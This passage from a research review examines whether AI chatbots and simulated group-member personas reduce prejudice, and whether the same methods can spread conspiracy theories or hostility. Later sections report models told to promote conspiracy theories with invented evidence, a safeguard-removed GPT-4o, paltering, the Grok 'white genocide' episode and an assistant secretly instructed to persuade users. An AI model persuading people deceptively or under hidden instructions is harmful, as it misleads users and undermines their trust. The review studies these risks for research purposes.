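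Participants' own positions on the issue did not shift, so feelings about a party can change without anyone changing their mind about policy. These feelings did not last. When 1,627 participants answered the questions again at least four weeks later, in what the researchers presented as an unrelated study, the only remaining difference was that people who had talked to an ally who disagreed with them still thought their own party was further from their view.

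People who had talked to either kind of opponent also said they were less willing to have such discussions in future. Kim and colleagues describe this question as one about the group the chatbot represented, so they were comparing willingness to talk to opponents with willingness to talk to allies. Most people would prefer allies whatever a chatbot had told them, so this result need not contradict the choice experiment, in which a persona made people more willing to talk to an opponent. The lower satisfaction is more worrying, because people who don't enjoy these conversations are unlikely to have more of them.

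### Chinese students in Japan and Canada

Unlike the partisan experiments, GroupEnvoy compared a persona with the same information presented without one. Hata and colleagues recruited 17 Japanese students who had no close Chinese friends and had never lived in China. The students discussed the shared dormitory in six small groups. Three groups spent half an hour consulting the persona, and the other three spent it with a document containing the material the persona was based on.

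The groups that used GroupEnvoy and the groups that read the document both improved on seven of the eight measures, including attitudes toward Chinese students and toward Chinese people in general. The GroupEnvoy groups did not improve significantly more than the readers on any of the eight. The researchers highlight intergroup anxiety, where the difference was largest. On a seven-point scale, anxiety fell from 5.30 to 4.13 among GroupEnvoy users and from 4.40 to 4.06 among readers.

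Hata and colleagues think a larger experiment might have confirmed the persona's advantage. That is possible with so few participants, but the scores suggest the advantage may reflect where the groups started. The persona groups happened to begin more anxious, and the two sets ended almost level. People with unusually high scores tend to score closer to the average on a second measurement, whatever happens in between. No group did the planning task without Chinese input, so some of the improvement in both sets may also come from an hour's constructive discussion about living together.

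In interviews, the persona's users mostly described feeling less anxious, while several readers said they now wanted to meet Chinese students. In the questionnaires, however, the wish for future contact rose by about 0.7 points among both users and readers. Some users said they had left it to GroupEnvoy to consider the Chinese students' point of view. Others said talking to an AI had only slightly softened their preconceptions because it was not the actual person.

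For the master's thesis *Can AI-Mediated Intergroup Contact Improve Intergroup Attitudes?* at the University of Victoria, Wu (2026) randomly assigned European Canadian undergraduates to a friendly 15-minute conversation with one of two chatbots. One spoke as a Chinese international student and used prompts that invited people to share personal things about their culture. The other had no ethnic identity and used similar prompts about friendship. The analysis covered 76 students who passed an attention check and correctly identified the chatbot's background.

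The groups did not differ significantly afterwards in warmth toward Chinese students or readiness for intercultural contact. Students liked the Chinese persona more than the other chatbot. One analysis also found a larger rise in interest in Chinese culture among students who talked to the persona, but another left that result uncertain. With 76 participants, Wu could have missed a small effect on warmth.

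Students in Canada who talked to the Chinese persona became warmer. Their rise was 0.32 relative to how much individual changes varied, close to the 0.37 that Lira Luttges and colleagues reported for their before-and-after experiment. But a comparison group in Canada showed that the persona's identity made no detectable difference to the rise. The similar rise in the American experiment would therefore be weak evidence on its own, but the persona clearly did better than the alternatives in the three-group and follow-up experiments.

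### Whether participants were being polite

A Democrat who spends ten minutes learning how Republicans think and then rates Republicans can probably guess what the researchers hope to find. Some participants may raise their ratings to be helpful. Participants who debated cats and dogs had no such hint, so this could produce a difference between the groups.

Kim and colleagues' experiment is less vulnerable to participants giving the answers they think the researchers want, because everyone in it discussed a political issue with a partisan chatbot. Participants would have had to guess which combination of party and opinion the researchers expected to work and adjust their answers to match. The researchers also cite evidence that experiments give similar results when participants know the purpose. Even so, they treat their immediate results as an upper limit on any lasting change.

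The choice experiment provides some evidence against politeness as the explanation, since participants who wanted to please the researchers had to spend three minutes with an opponent to do so. But this asked little of them, as most people in the control group chose the opponent anyway. The rapid fading of the effect is also inconclusive, because it fits both politeness and a real but short-lived change of feeling.

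A fairer test would collect the ratings in a setting that participants don't connect with the conversation. Kim and colleagues did this by presenting their follow-up as a separate study, but at least four weeks had passed and almost all the effects were gone. Doing the same a day after the conversation would help show whether the effects disappeared because participants had only been polite or because they forgot.

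### From parties to ethnic and stigmatised groups

Nearly all the favourable evidence concerns American political parties. The strongest evidence on warmth comes from the three-group and follow-up experiments, which included only Democrats. Republicans also became warmer in the before-and-after experiment, but it had no comparison group. Kim and colleagues do provide controlled evidence for Republicans, who responded to the agreeing opponent but not reliably to the disagreeing ally.

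The results may well not carry over to ethnic groups. A party is partly a set of opinions, so a persona can correct a false belief about its party just by stating its opinions. Prejudice against an ethnic group is often about its members' character or the threat they supposedly pose, and a chatbot's view on clean energy does little to counter that. If synthetic contact works by providing information, it should work best where the prejudice rests on a factual mistake about the group's opinions.

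Ratings of an opposing party also have more room to rise. Before their conversations, Democrats in the follow-up experiment rated Republicans at about 20 out of 100, whereas the Japanese students rated Chinese students slightly above the middle of the scale. People tend to be more open about disliking a party than about disliking an ethnic group, so a questionnaire may not capture some of the ethnic prejudice that a persona is supposed to reduce.

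It also matters which members of a group the persona represents. In the GroupEnvoy interviews, only two of the 17 Japanese students said their view of Chinese people in general had changed. One student explained that international students come because they want to learn about Japan, which isn't true of all Chinese people. Psychologists call this subtyping, which means treating a whole subgroup as a likeable exception. A persona based on refugees at a university might have the same problem. The questionnaires showed more improvement than the interviews, but the study had no comparison group without Chinese input, so it is hard to know how much of that improvement to believe.

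Simulated contact may be more likely to improve attitudes toward people with mental illness. *From Interaction to Attitude* (2025) notes substantial evidence that social contact reduces the stigma of mental illness. *Disclosure is not destigmatization*, an article on AI and mental illness, describes a small set of studies in which chatbots and animated characters reduced blame, fear and the wish to keep one's distance, and made people more willing to help. Those systems were built to reduce stigma, so the article warns against concluding that AI generally does so. Because some also included education or empathy exercises, the results can't be credited to the personas alone.

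Most of these experiments used a single conversation. Both Lira Luttges and colleagues and Kim and colleagues suggest that repeated conversations might have more lasting effects, but neither team has tested this. The three-day experiment with Black and white avatars would begin to test it. In *AI-driven digital humans for E-contact* (2025), Manfredi and colleagues planned for each day's conversation to move from personal experiences to a shared task. They would tell participants that the study was testing a new app, which makes its purpose harder to guess, and would measure attitudes again after a week. They published the plan in June 2025 and do not appear to have published results since.

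## Can an AI reduce prejudice without posing as a group member?

A chatbot can talk about immigrants without claiming to be one. If that reduces prejudice as well as a persona does, a false identity is hard to justify, because the builder could get the same result without lying. There would also be little reason to use a labelled persona, which still speaks in a group's name. Several chatbots with no group identity have reduced prejudice, usually by small amounts, but nobody seems to have tested one against a persona that uses the same stories and arguments.

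### How deep canvassing works

Most of these chatbots imitate deep canvassing, a long, non-judgmental conversation in which people exchange personal stories. Kalla and Broockman (2020), in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation*, tested it in three field experiments with 230 canvassers and 6,869 American voters. A conversation took about ten minutes and went roughly like this:

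1. The canvasser knocks or phones unannounced, asks for the voter's view on a policy, and asks what considerations they see on each side.
2. The two exchange stories. In the immigration experiment, canvassers talked about immigrants they knew, or about themselves if they were immigrants. They asked voters about a time when someone had shown them compassion.
3. The canvasser shows interest in whatever the voter says and doesn't criticise it, even if it is hostile.
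4. The canvasser asks questions that lead voters to work out for themselves what the stories imply.
5. Only then does the canvasser correct misconceptions, argue for the policy, and ask whether the voter's view has changed.

The reasoning is that people resist persuasion partly because admitting a mistake hurts their self-image. A story is harder to argue with than a statistic, and people who feel respected have less need to defend themselves.

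| Experiment | Conversation | Reduction in prejudice (*d*) | Last survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, unauthorised immigrants | Stories and arguments, in person | 0.07 | 3–6 months |
| 1, unauthorised immigrants | Arguments without stories, in person | No detectable effect | 3–6 months |
| 2, transgender people | Participants' stories and a video, in person | 0.08 | 1 month |
| 2, transgender people | Video story only, in person | 0.09 | 1 month |
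| 3, transgender people | Participants' stories, by phone | 0.05 | 1 month |

These effects are averages over all the follow-up surveys. They include people who answered the door or phone but refused to talk, so the effect on those who took part was larger. Politeness is an unlikely explanation, because the surveys appeared unrelated to the canvassing. In the first experiment, conversations with stories lasted 11 minutes on average and those without lasted 5, so some of the difference in effect may come from the extra time.

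Kalla and Broockman also provide the best evidence on whether the speaker has to belong to the group. In the first experiment, the overall effect on prejudice and policy views was 0.12 when the canvasser was an immigrant and 0.08 when the canvasser was not. Both effects were clear, so canvassers evidently didn't have to be immigrants to change people's views. The difference between the two effects was not clear, though immigrants may still have a sizeable advantage that the experiment was too small to detect.

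In the video condition, canvassers didn't even need to know a member of the group. They played a clip on their phones in which a transgender woman described how a restaurant manager had tried to make her use the men's restroom until other customers intervened. They then discussed the clip with the voter, usually without telling stories of their own. An AI could do the same with a real person's story, without having to pretend the story was its own.

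### Deep canvassing by AI

Costello, Pennycook and colleagues, in *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, randomly assigned 1,108 American adults to talk with an AI about either immigration or smartphones, in conversations with a similar structure. Immediately afterwards, those who had discussed immigration were less prejudiced (*d* = 0.12) and more supportive of pro-immigration policies (*d* = 0.14). Five weeks later, during the 2024 election campaign, their prejudice was still 2.56 points lower on a 100-point scale.

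It's hard to say how much of the effect lasted. *Deep canvassing using AI*, an earlier version of the paper, put it at 30–40%, but the share seems higher based on the 2.56 points. If prejudice scores had a standard deviation of about 25 points, the initial effect was about 3 points, so most of it would have lasted.

Costello and colleagues also found that, in the transcripts, the best predictor of attitude change was a sequence in which the AI asked about the participant's experience with immigration, the participant said they had none, and the AI told a concrete story about an immigrant. Exchanges that only conveyed information did not predict change. This agrees with the canvassing experiments, but the study did not assign the sequences at random, and people who know little about immigrants may simply be easier to persuade. The finding fits poorly with the suggestion by Lira Luttges and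 colleagues that synthetic contact works mainly through information. Both could be right if people dislike an opposing party because they misjudge its opinions, but dislike immigrants for other reasons.

Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, tried a related method on attitudes to transgender people. They randomised 2,877 Americans to about six exchanges with GPT-4o or to no conversation. A questionnaire first measured how much participants valued care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers instructed the chatbot to act as an expert persuader, draw out and affirm the person's values, argue for transgender rights in terms of those values, and then suggest an action, such as contacting lawmakers.

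The conversation raised warmth toward transgender people by 3.9 to 5.2 points, depending on the analysis, or a *d* of roughly 0.13 to 0.17 based on the published standard errors. A week later, the adjusted estimates were below 2 points and could easily be due to chance. Willingness to take action had also mostly returned to normal. Agreement with statements about transgender rights is a partial exception, because the main adjusted estimate was 0.09 standard deviations both times. But fewer than half the participants returned, so the later estimate is too uncertain to show that the effect lasted.

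Even the immediate effect is open to doubt. About 12% of those assigned to the conversation dropped out, compared with 1.5% of those assigned to no conversation. If most of those who left disliked what the chatbot was telling them, the rest would look more sympathetic even if nobody had changed their mind. Under the most unfavourable assumptions about who left, only the rise in willingness to act stays above zero. The study also had no control conversation, so the effect of the arguments can't be separated from that of a pleasant chat.

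The chatbot in this experiment did not pose as a transgender person, but its instructions allowed it to tell simulated personal stories. In one published conversation, it referred to "those of us who believe in compassion and fairness", which made it sound like a member of the participant's moral community. A builder who keeps a chatbot from posing as an outgroup member can therefore still end up with one that poses as an ingroup member, which may well be more persuasive.

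In *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave their chatbot less freedom. It detected the topics that people raised on social media and replied with prewritten messages, including third-person accounts of transgender people's experiences. The researchers adapted the scripts from those of transgender allies in an earlier canvassing study. The chatbot reduced prejudice in the adjusted analyses, but again many more people dropped out of one group than the other, and the researchers could not rule out an effect of zero. The design still has an ethical advantage because someone can check every story before the chatbot sends it. A language model that tells immigrants' stories in the third person avoids claiming a false identity, but it can still invent the people it describes.

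### Correcting false beliefs about Jews

In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues relied on facts instead of stories. They recruited 1,224 American adults who thought at least one of six antisemitic conspiracy theories was more likely true than false. Participants explained in their own words what they believed and why, and some then debated it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers had instructed the model to persuade them with the strongest case it could make, focusing on facts and not on scolding, but had given it no identity, Jewish or otherwise.

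The other participants chatted with the same model about working from home. Afterwards, some of them also read a message saying that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous. The message revealed what the researchers wanted but gave no counterevidence, so it is a good check on whether participants were just being polite. The debate lowered confidence in the belief by 13.1 points out of 100 compared with the chat alone, and by 9.3 points compared with the chat plus the message.

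Feelings toward Jews were harder to change. Across all participants, the debate raised favourability by less than a point compared with the chat, which could be due to chance. Many participants already saw Jews favourably, despite believing a conspiracy theory about them. Among the 266 who had rated Jews below 50 out of 100, the debate raised favourability by 7.33 points compared with the chat (*d* = 0.45) and by 6.07 compared with the chat plus the message. ADL's *Experimental AI Chatbots Significantly Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (2025), a press release from the anti-antisemitism organisation that supported the study, gives the 7.33-point rise in its subtitle as a 25% improvement, a figure that applies to about a fifth of the participants.

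About five weeks later, 896 people answered the questions again. Rabb and colleagues estimate that 53% of the improvement in favourability remained among those who had started out unfavourable. They based this on how well each person's immediate change predicted their change at follow-up. But ratings can shift for reasons unrelated to the debate, and those shifts may last too. A simple comparison of the randomised groups after five weeks found a significant difference in conspiracy beliefs but not in favourability. The unfavourable group was too small for this result to show whether their warmer feelings lasted.

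### The chatbot's manner and voice

Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, describe the two experiments that linked receptive chatbots to warmer feelings. Each participant talked with one of three chatbots. One argued firmly against the participant's view on a polarised subject, such as gun regulation or aid to Ukraine. The receptive one also argued against the participant's view, but acknowledged other positions and asked questions. The third discussed a non-political topic.

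Both opposing chatbots made participants' views less extreme than the non-political one did. The receptive chatbot also made participants feel warmer toward people who disagreed with them and more willing to talk to such people in future. A chatbot that listens well while disagreeing therefore seems to improve feelings toward opponents even when it is not presented as one of them. Further research could test how long this lasts.

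An experiment in *PNAS* varied the speaker's apparent identity while keeping its instructions the same. Dolan (2026) reports in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* that Ethan Busby and colleagues recruited about 4,300 American adults in May and June 2025. An AI phoned them and used a randomly chosen male or female voice to argue about spending on either national defence or aid to the poor.

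Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, adds that the calls lasted two to three minutes and used GPT-4o with 14 synthetic voices. The researchers had told participants they would be dealing with an AI, but the caller didn't say it was one. On average, people moved toward the AI's position, whichever kind of voice they heard.

The voice may still have mattered in particular cases. *The Sound of Persuasion*, the research group's own summary, reports a penalty for female voices that took positions at odds with gender stereotypes, but describes it as a small effect from an exploratory analysis that needs further testing. If the effect is real, people respond to a speaker's identity when they think it bears on the subject. Being a refugee bears on a conversation about refugees far more than a female voice bears on the defence budget, so the overall result can't show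 that group identity is irrelevant. The callers also didn't claim any personal experience.

### An AI that lets real members do the talking

Before anyone built a persona such as GroupEnvoy, Sahab and colleagues used AI to help real members of hostile groups talk to each other. They ran the experiment in Afghanistan in 2022, after the Taliban returned to power and ethnic tensions rose. The 128 participants worked in online groups of four, each with two Pashtuns and two Tajiks or Hazaras. They drafted a proposal for the country's frozen assets in a two-hour live session, then spent three days on a plan to improve informal settlements, posting whenever it suited them.

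A conversational agent with no ethnic identity guided the discussion in three-quarters of the groups. Participants in these groups contributed more ideas and wrote at greater length than those in groups without the agent, and their prejudice and anxiety fell more. The researchers measured prejudice by asking participants how close a relationship they would accept with someone from the other group, on a scale from marriage to expulsion from the country.

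The comparison is less certain because only eight groups worked without the agent, and participants with and without it began about a third of a standard deviation apart on prejudice. Still, the study shows a use of AI that needs no simulated group member and gives disadvantaged groups a chance to be heard. But this use cannot help people who refuse to meet the other side. The researchers also excluded 233 applicants whose English wasn't good enough, which supports Hata and colleagues' objection that a facilitator can't supply a shared language.

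### What a persona would have to add

The persona experiments look stronger than Costello and colleagues' study at first and weaker later. The Republican persona's effect was 0.46 straight after the conversation and 0.05 after a week. Costello and colleagues found an initial effect of 0.12 and still detected an effect after five weeks. This comparison does not establish that personas work quickly and deep canvassing lasts.

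The clearest persona results concern Democrats' warmth toward Republicans, which started low and so had plenty of room to rise. Costello and colleagues measured prejudice against immigrants in a broader sample. Rabb and colleagues included only people who believed a conspiracy theory, and favourability toward Jews clearly rose only among the roughly one in five who started out unfavourable. The comparison conditions ranged from a chat about smartphones to no conversation. The tasks also differed, since participants were supposed to learn from the Republican persona, whereas the deep canvassing chatbots were designed to change people's minds.

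Newer models might also do better than the ones in these experiments. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters, mainly because it could supply more information faster. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. These results concern persuasion and donations, not prejudice, but an AI doesn't need to belong to any group to supply more information faster.

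The best argument for a persona is that contact theory is about meeting an outgroup member, and people may treat a story as more than an anecdote when the speaker says "this happened to me". Chicago Booth's *Who's asking?* describes research in which a story's perspective and the fundraiser's identity both influenced people's intentions to donate, so either could matter here. The best argument against is that canvassers who were not immigrants, and canvassers who showed a stranger's video, still reduced prejudice. Wu's experiment in Canada came closest to a direct test, and the Chinese persona did not clearly outperform the chatbot with no ethnic identity. But the experiment was small, and the two chatbots discussed different subjects.

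A decisive experiment would use one model, one set of true stories from consenting group members, and the same arguments throughout. It would assign people at random to one of four conversations:

| Speaker | What participants believe | How it tells the story |
|---|---|---|
| AI as itself | They are talking to an AI | In the third person |
| Labelled persona | They are talking to an AI that plays a group member | In the first person |
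| Hidden persona | They are talking to a real group member | In the first person |
| Control | They are talking to an AI | No story, unrelated topic |

Comparing the first two conversations would show whether playing a group member helps. Comparing the labelled and hidden personas would show whether people have to believe the group member is real. Because the hidden persona requires deception, researchers could begin with the other three conversations. They should measure prejudice in a seemingly unrelated survey, within days and again at least a month later.

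Such an experiment would need about 1,600 people per group to reliably detect an advantage of 0.1 standard deviations, and about 6,300 per group to detect one of 0.05, though measuring prejudice beforehand would reduce both numbers. Researchers should also decide in advance how large an advantage would matter, because a small experiment that finds no difference can't show that an AI works just as well without posing as a group member.

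## Can the same methods make people think worse of a group?

A chatbot can make people more confident in a conspiracy theory about as effectively as it can make them doubt one. It may well also be able to make them more hostile to another group, but no published experiment appears to have shown this. Most of the evidence on harm is indirect, and some of it is reassuring.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

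In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues report four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 could continue. They then chatted, usually for five to ten minutes, with a language model that they knew was an AI. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue either for the theory or against it.

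The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard version. The third also used the standard version, but with instructions to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth compared four newer models. The models were allowed to invent evidence in every experiment except the third. The table leaves out GPT-5.2, which mostly did not follow its instructions.

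| Experiment | Model | Change when arguing for | Change when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1,092 people) | GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| 2 (814 people) | GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| 3 (818 people) | GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| 4 (1,272 people, four models) | Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
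| 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| 4 | Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

In the first two experiments, arguing for the truth gave the model no detectable advantage on average. Removing the safeguards made little difference, because the standard GPT-4o argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was supposed to. None of the experiments had a control group that discussed another topic, but in earlier studies with the same method, such groups hardly changed their beliefs.

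Large changes in belief were more often towards the truth, though the averages don't show this. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. But participants rated the arguments for the theory as stronger, and their trust in AI rose more after hearing them. People therefore can't rely much on their impressions of a chatbot to tell whether it is misleading them.

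Instructing the model to be accurate cut the effect of its arguments for a theory by roughly two-thirds but did not clearly weaken its arguments against one. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't, often because it ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. When it did promote the theory, it had only 64% of the standard model's effect. Costello and colleagues attribute the remaining effect to paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression.

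GPT-5.2 behaved much like a model under that instruction, although it had permission to lie. When told to promote a theory, it did so in 21% of conversations, argued against the theory in 63% and declined in 16%. People who were supposed to hear the case for their theory ended up 14 points less confident in it. The other three models complied in 88% to 97% of conversations, so a more capable model doesn't automatically resist such requests.

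Corrections worked well. After the model had argued for a theory, participants learned that it might have used false information, and a new copy of GPT-4o then rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, confidence in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. But the correction came within minutes, from a model that could read the whole earlier conversation. Someone who talks to a deceptive chatbot outside an experiment is unlikely to get such a correction.

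In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. When the model argued against a theory, the proportion who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When the model argued for the theory, that proportion rose by at most 9 points, which could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that people worry about their reputation when they share doubtful claims. That worry would slow the spread of a false belief but wouldn't stop people from holding it privately.

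### Believing in a plot and disliking a group

Conspiracy belief and prejudice are different outcomes. A person can come to believe that the US government was behind the 9/11 attacks without feeling colder toward any ethnic or religious group.

Even when a conspiracy theory accuses a group, people's belief in it and their feelings toward the group can change separately. The AI debates run by Rabb and colleagues weakened belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories far more than they improved feelings toward Jews. If promoting such a theory also changed beliefs far more than feelings, a chatbot that did so would spread a slander without making most people dislike Jews. That isn't a safe assumption, because participants who already viewed Jews favourably had much more room for their feelings to worsen than to improve.

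### Attempts to push groups apart

The closest thing to a direct test is *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (2026), by Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst. In the study, 658 white, non-Latino Americans exchanged five rounds of messages with GPT-4o. The chatbot argued to one group that immigrants from Latin America and other Americans share one identity, and to another that immigrants can be both Latin American and American. It told a third group that immigrants and other Americans are separate peoples, divided by language and clashing values, who struggle to live together. The control group discussed technology with it.

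Compared with the control group, the divisive chatbot had no detectable effect on how separate immigrants seemed to participants (*d* = −0.04), how much participants valued diversity or how willing they were to help immigrants. Both unifying chatbots made immigrants seem less separate, by about 0.3 standard deviations. Jeboda and colleagues conclude that a single conversation is better at loosening group boundaries than at building them.

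This is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Given the margin of error, the divisive chatbot may have increased perceived separateness by about 0.17 standard deviations. That is more than AI deep canvassing reduced prejudice toward undocumented immigrants, so the experiment could have failed to detect a harm as large as that benefit. The researchers also excluded a quarter to a third of the people who talked to the unifying chatbots, because they could not say afterwards what the chatbot had argued, so the benefits may be smaller among less attentive people.

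The experiment measured how people categorised immigrants, what they thought of diversity and whether they would help, but not hostility itself. The chatbot made arguments about immigrants in general and avoided emotional appeals, so participants never talked to a simulated immigrant who was unpleasant to them.

In a persona experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants felt cooler toward their own party when a simulated ally disagreed with them than when one agreed. Some of that difference may come from the agreeable ally making people like their party more. A simulated opponent who disagreed did not make people colder toward the other party, but the researchers had told it to stay civil, and a malicious builder would have no reason to give that instruction.

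A model's own leanings may also limit its ability to make people think worse of a group. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues assigned 616 people in Britain either to talk aloud with GPT-4o about feminism or to record their own views. When the model argued that feminism had gone too far, opinion moved 0.38 points toward that view on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with people who only recorded their views. When it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, opinion moved 0.96 points the other way. Feminism is a movement, so neither result measures hostility to women or men.

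The model may have been less persuasive when arguing that feminism had gone too far because it often failed to address objections. In the transcripts, when participants disagreed, it addressed their reasons in only 24.5% of conversations and otherwise tended to hedge or change the subject. When it argued the opposite position, it addressed the reasons of 82.7% of those who disagreed. Frantzi and colleagues think the model's training favoured one side, but they accept that there may be fewer good arguments for the other.

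Either way, this offers little protection. The researchers had asked GPT-4o only to hold its position if it was tenable. When Costello and colleagues told it to make the strongest possible case and let it invent evidence, it argued for conspiracy theories about as effectively as it argued against them.

There is firmer evidence that reading hostile material on social media makes people feel colder toward political opponents. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, ran a ten-day experiment with 1,256 consenting users of X during the 2024 US election campaign. For the last seven days, a browser extension added to some users' feeds about 11 posts a day that expressed contempt for political opponents or democratic norms. Those users ended up 2.5 degrees colder toward the other party on a feeling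 thermometer than users with unaltered feeds. Moving such posts lower in the feed made other users 2.1 degrees warmer.

Those effects are small and similar in size, so they do not suggest that making people colder is harder than making them warmer. The posts came from other users' feeds, and nobody had a conversation with their writers. The users also saw the posts repeatedly for a week, unlike participants in the single-conversation experiments.

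### Grok and the invented benefit recipient

An AI can spread claims against a group without any persona. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things, such as baseball and sinus treatments (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). The claim is false, and it casts Black South Africans as the killers of a white minority.

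Velez and colleagues think the episode illustrates a wider worry that companies could change a chatbot's instructions or training to steer what millions of users believe. Grok was a clumsy example because people easily notice when a chatbot raises a political subject unprompted, and they may use it less as a result.

A subtler tactic is to invent a member of the group. Late in 2025, fabricated videos of supposed recipients of US food benefits circulated online. Viewers can generalize from the person in such a video to recipients as a whole, even if the video makes no claim about them.

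Psychologists studied this kind of inference long before AI-generated video. Macmillan's *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes* summarises a 1980 experiment by Hamill and colleagues. People who heard one vivid story about a person who abused the welfare system became less positive about welfare, and it made no difference whether the researchers described that person as typical or atypical of recipients.

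The usual explanation is that people remember a vivid person more easily than a statistic. When they later judge the whole group, they think of that person first and treat them as typical. Several examples sway people more than one does, and AI makes it easy to produce more.

People may dismiss a sympathetic persona as an exception to its group, but they may not dismiss a hostile one as easily. In the welfare experiment, people thought worse of welfare recipients even though they were told that the abuser was an exception.

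*Negativity bias in intergroup contact* (Paolini, Gibbs and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of earlier studies of real meetings and also found that negative contact affects attitudes more than positive contact does. The difference was especially large among prejudiced people, with stigmatised groups, and when people could choose whether to have contact. Much of this would apply to a chat with a persona, which people can usually start or leave as they please.

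This seems to contradict the finding that a chatbot can weaken group boundaries more easily than it can create them. Both could be true, because the divisive chatbot lectured people about immigrants, while Paolini and colleagues studied unpleasant encounters. If the encounter is what matters, an obnoxious persona could do more damage than arguments about cultural difference. Nobody appears to have tested such a persona, and testing one on unsuspecting people would be hard to justify.

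A vivid invented person may also be harder to correct than a false claim. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* reports experiments in which deepfakes, realistic but fabricated videos, kept influencing people's judgement even after a warning. If the same is true of a video showing an invented benefit cheat, labelling it as AI-generated would reduce the damage but not undo all of it.

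Hostile output can also hurt the group's own members. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), researchers asked members of stereotyped groups to prompt language models into giving discriminatory answers. Afterwards, they were more distressed and thought that other people valued their group less. The published statistics imply only about 20 participants, and people who seek out insults may react differently from those who come across them by accident.

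### Whether safeguards favour the good uses

Someone who builds personas to reduce prejudice could argue that this dual-use technology is better suited to helpful uses than harmful ones, because rules about truthfulness restrict liars more than honest people. The conspiracy experiments support this, since the instruction to be accurate weakened only the case for the theories.

The partisan experiments also offer some support. Even the exaggerated Republican persona built by Lira Luttges and colleagues made Democrats' beliefs more accurate, so someone trying to make Democrats think worse of Republicans would have needed a persona more extreme than the Republicans they already imagined. More accurate beliefs help a group when people think worse of it than it deserves, but they help less when people's views are roughly right or too generous.

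However, a bad actor can choose another model. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, gave eight models 472 unethical persuasion tasks, such as financial scams. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of them, while Mistral-7B accepted most. Those models are now old, but GPT-5.2 and its three rivals differed just as sharply in 2026. People can also download open-weight models and retrain them to refuse less. Keeping the prompts secret would hardly help, since a persona needs only a short prompt.

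Refusals are still worth having because they stop casual misuse, and they matter most in the popular chatbots people already trust. But they can't protect users from a company that decides to steer its own chatbot.

Truthfulness is also a weaker safeguard against prejudice than against conspiracy theories. Most of the theories in the experiments were false, so a model that stuck to the facts had trouble defending them, though even in the most accurate quarter of conversations promoting a conspiracy theory, confidence in the theory rose by 5 to 12 points. Every large group includes some people who have done terrible things, so a chatbot could give users a grossly false picture of the rest by accurately describing only those people.

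A strict rule against invention would also rule out many well-meant personas, because a fictional refugee's journey is as made up as a fictional benefit cheat's fraud. A rule that allowed the first and banned the second would depend on the builder's aims, and people disagree about which groups deserve more sympathy. Requiring every personal story to come from a real, consenting member of the group would avoid that dispute by excluding both. It would still allow a persona such as GroupEnvoy, or a chatbot that tells true stories in the third person.

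## How much can a chatbot persuade people who do not notice it?

Secretly instructing an everyday AI assistant to argue about a policy changes its users' opinions very little, because the policy seldom comes up and the arguments have to be brief. Hidden persuasion works better when people are already discussing the subject, as in a debate forum.

"Hidden" persuasion can mean that people do not know that the speaker is an AI, that it aims to persuade them, or who set that aim. For example, a persona posing as a refugee in an online debate can argue its case openly while hiding that it is an AI and who is behind it.

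### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

Velez and colleagues tested hidden persuasion in something close to ordinary use. They built an assistant much like ChatGPT, with web search, voice and a daily news digest, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks first, to get used to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of three groups for eight weeks:

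- 1,422 people had an assistant with a secret instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached.
- 1,106 people kept the unmodified assistant.
- 632 people also kept the unmodified assistant, but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI.

The secret instruction allowed the assistant to mention UBI at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only if the conversation had already touched on a related topic such as jobs, taxes or automation. The researchers chose UBI partly because few Americans have firm views on it, and they paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, both of which should have made hidden persuasion easier.

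After eight weeks, the hidden arguments had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while the single overt conversation moved it by 0.36. On a question about paying every adult citizen $1,500 a month, this corresponds to a shift of 1 percentage point from the hidden arguments and 21 from the overt conversation. The 1-point shift could easily be due to chance.

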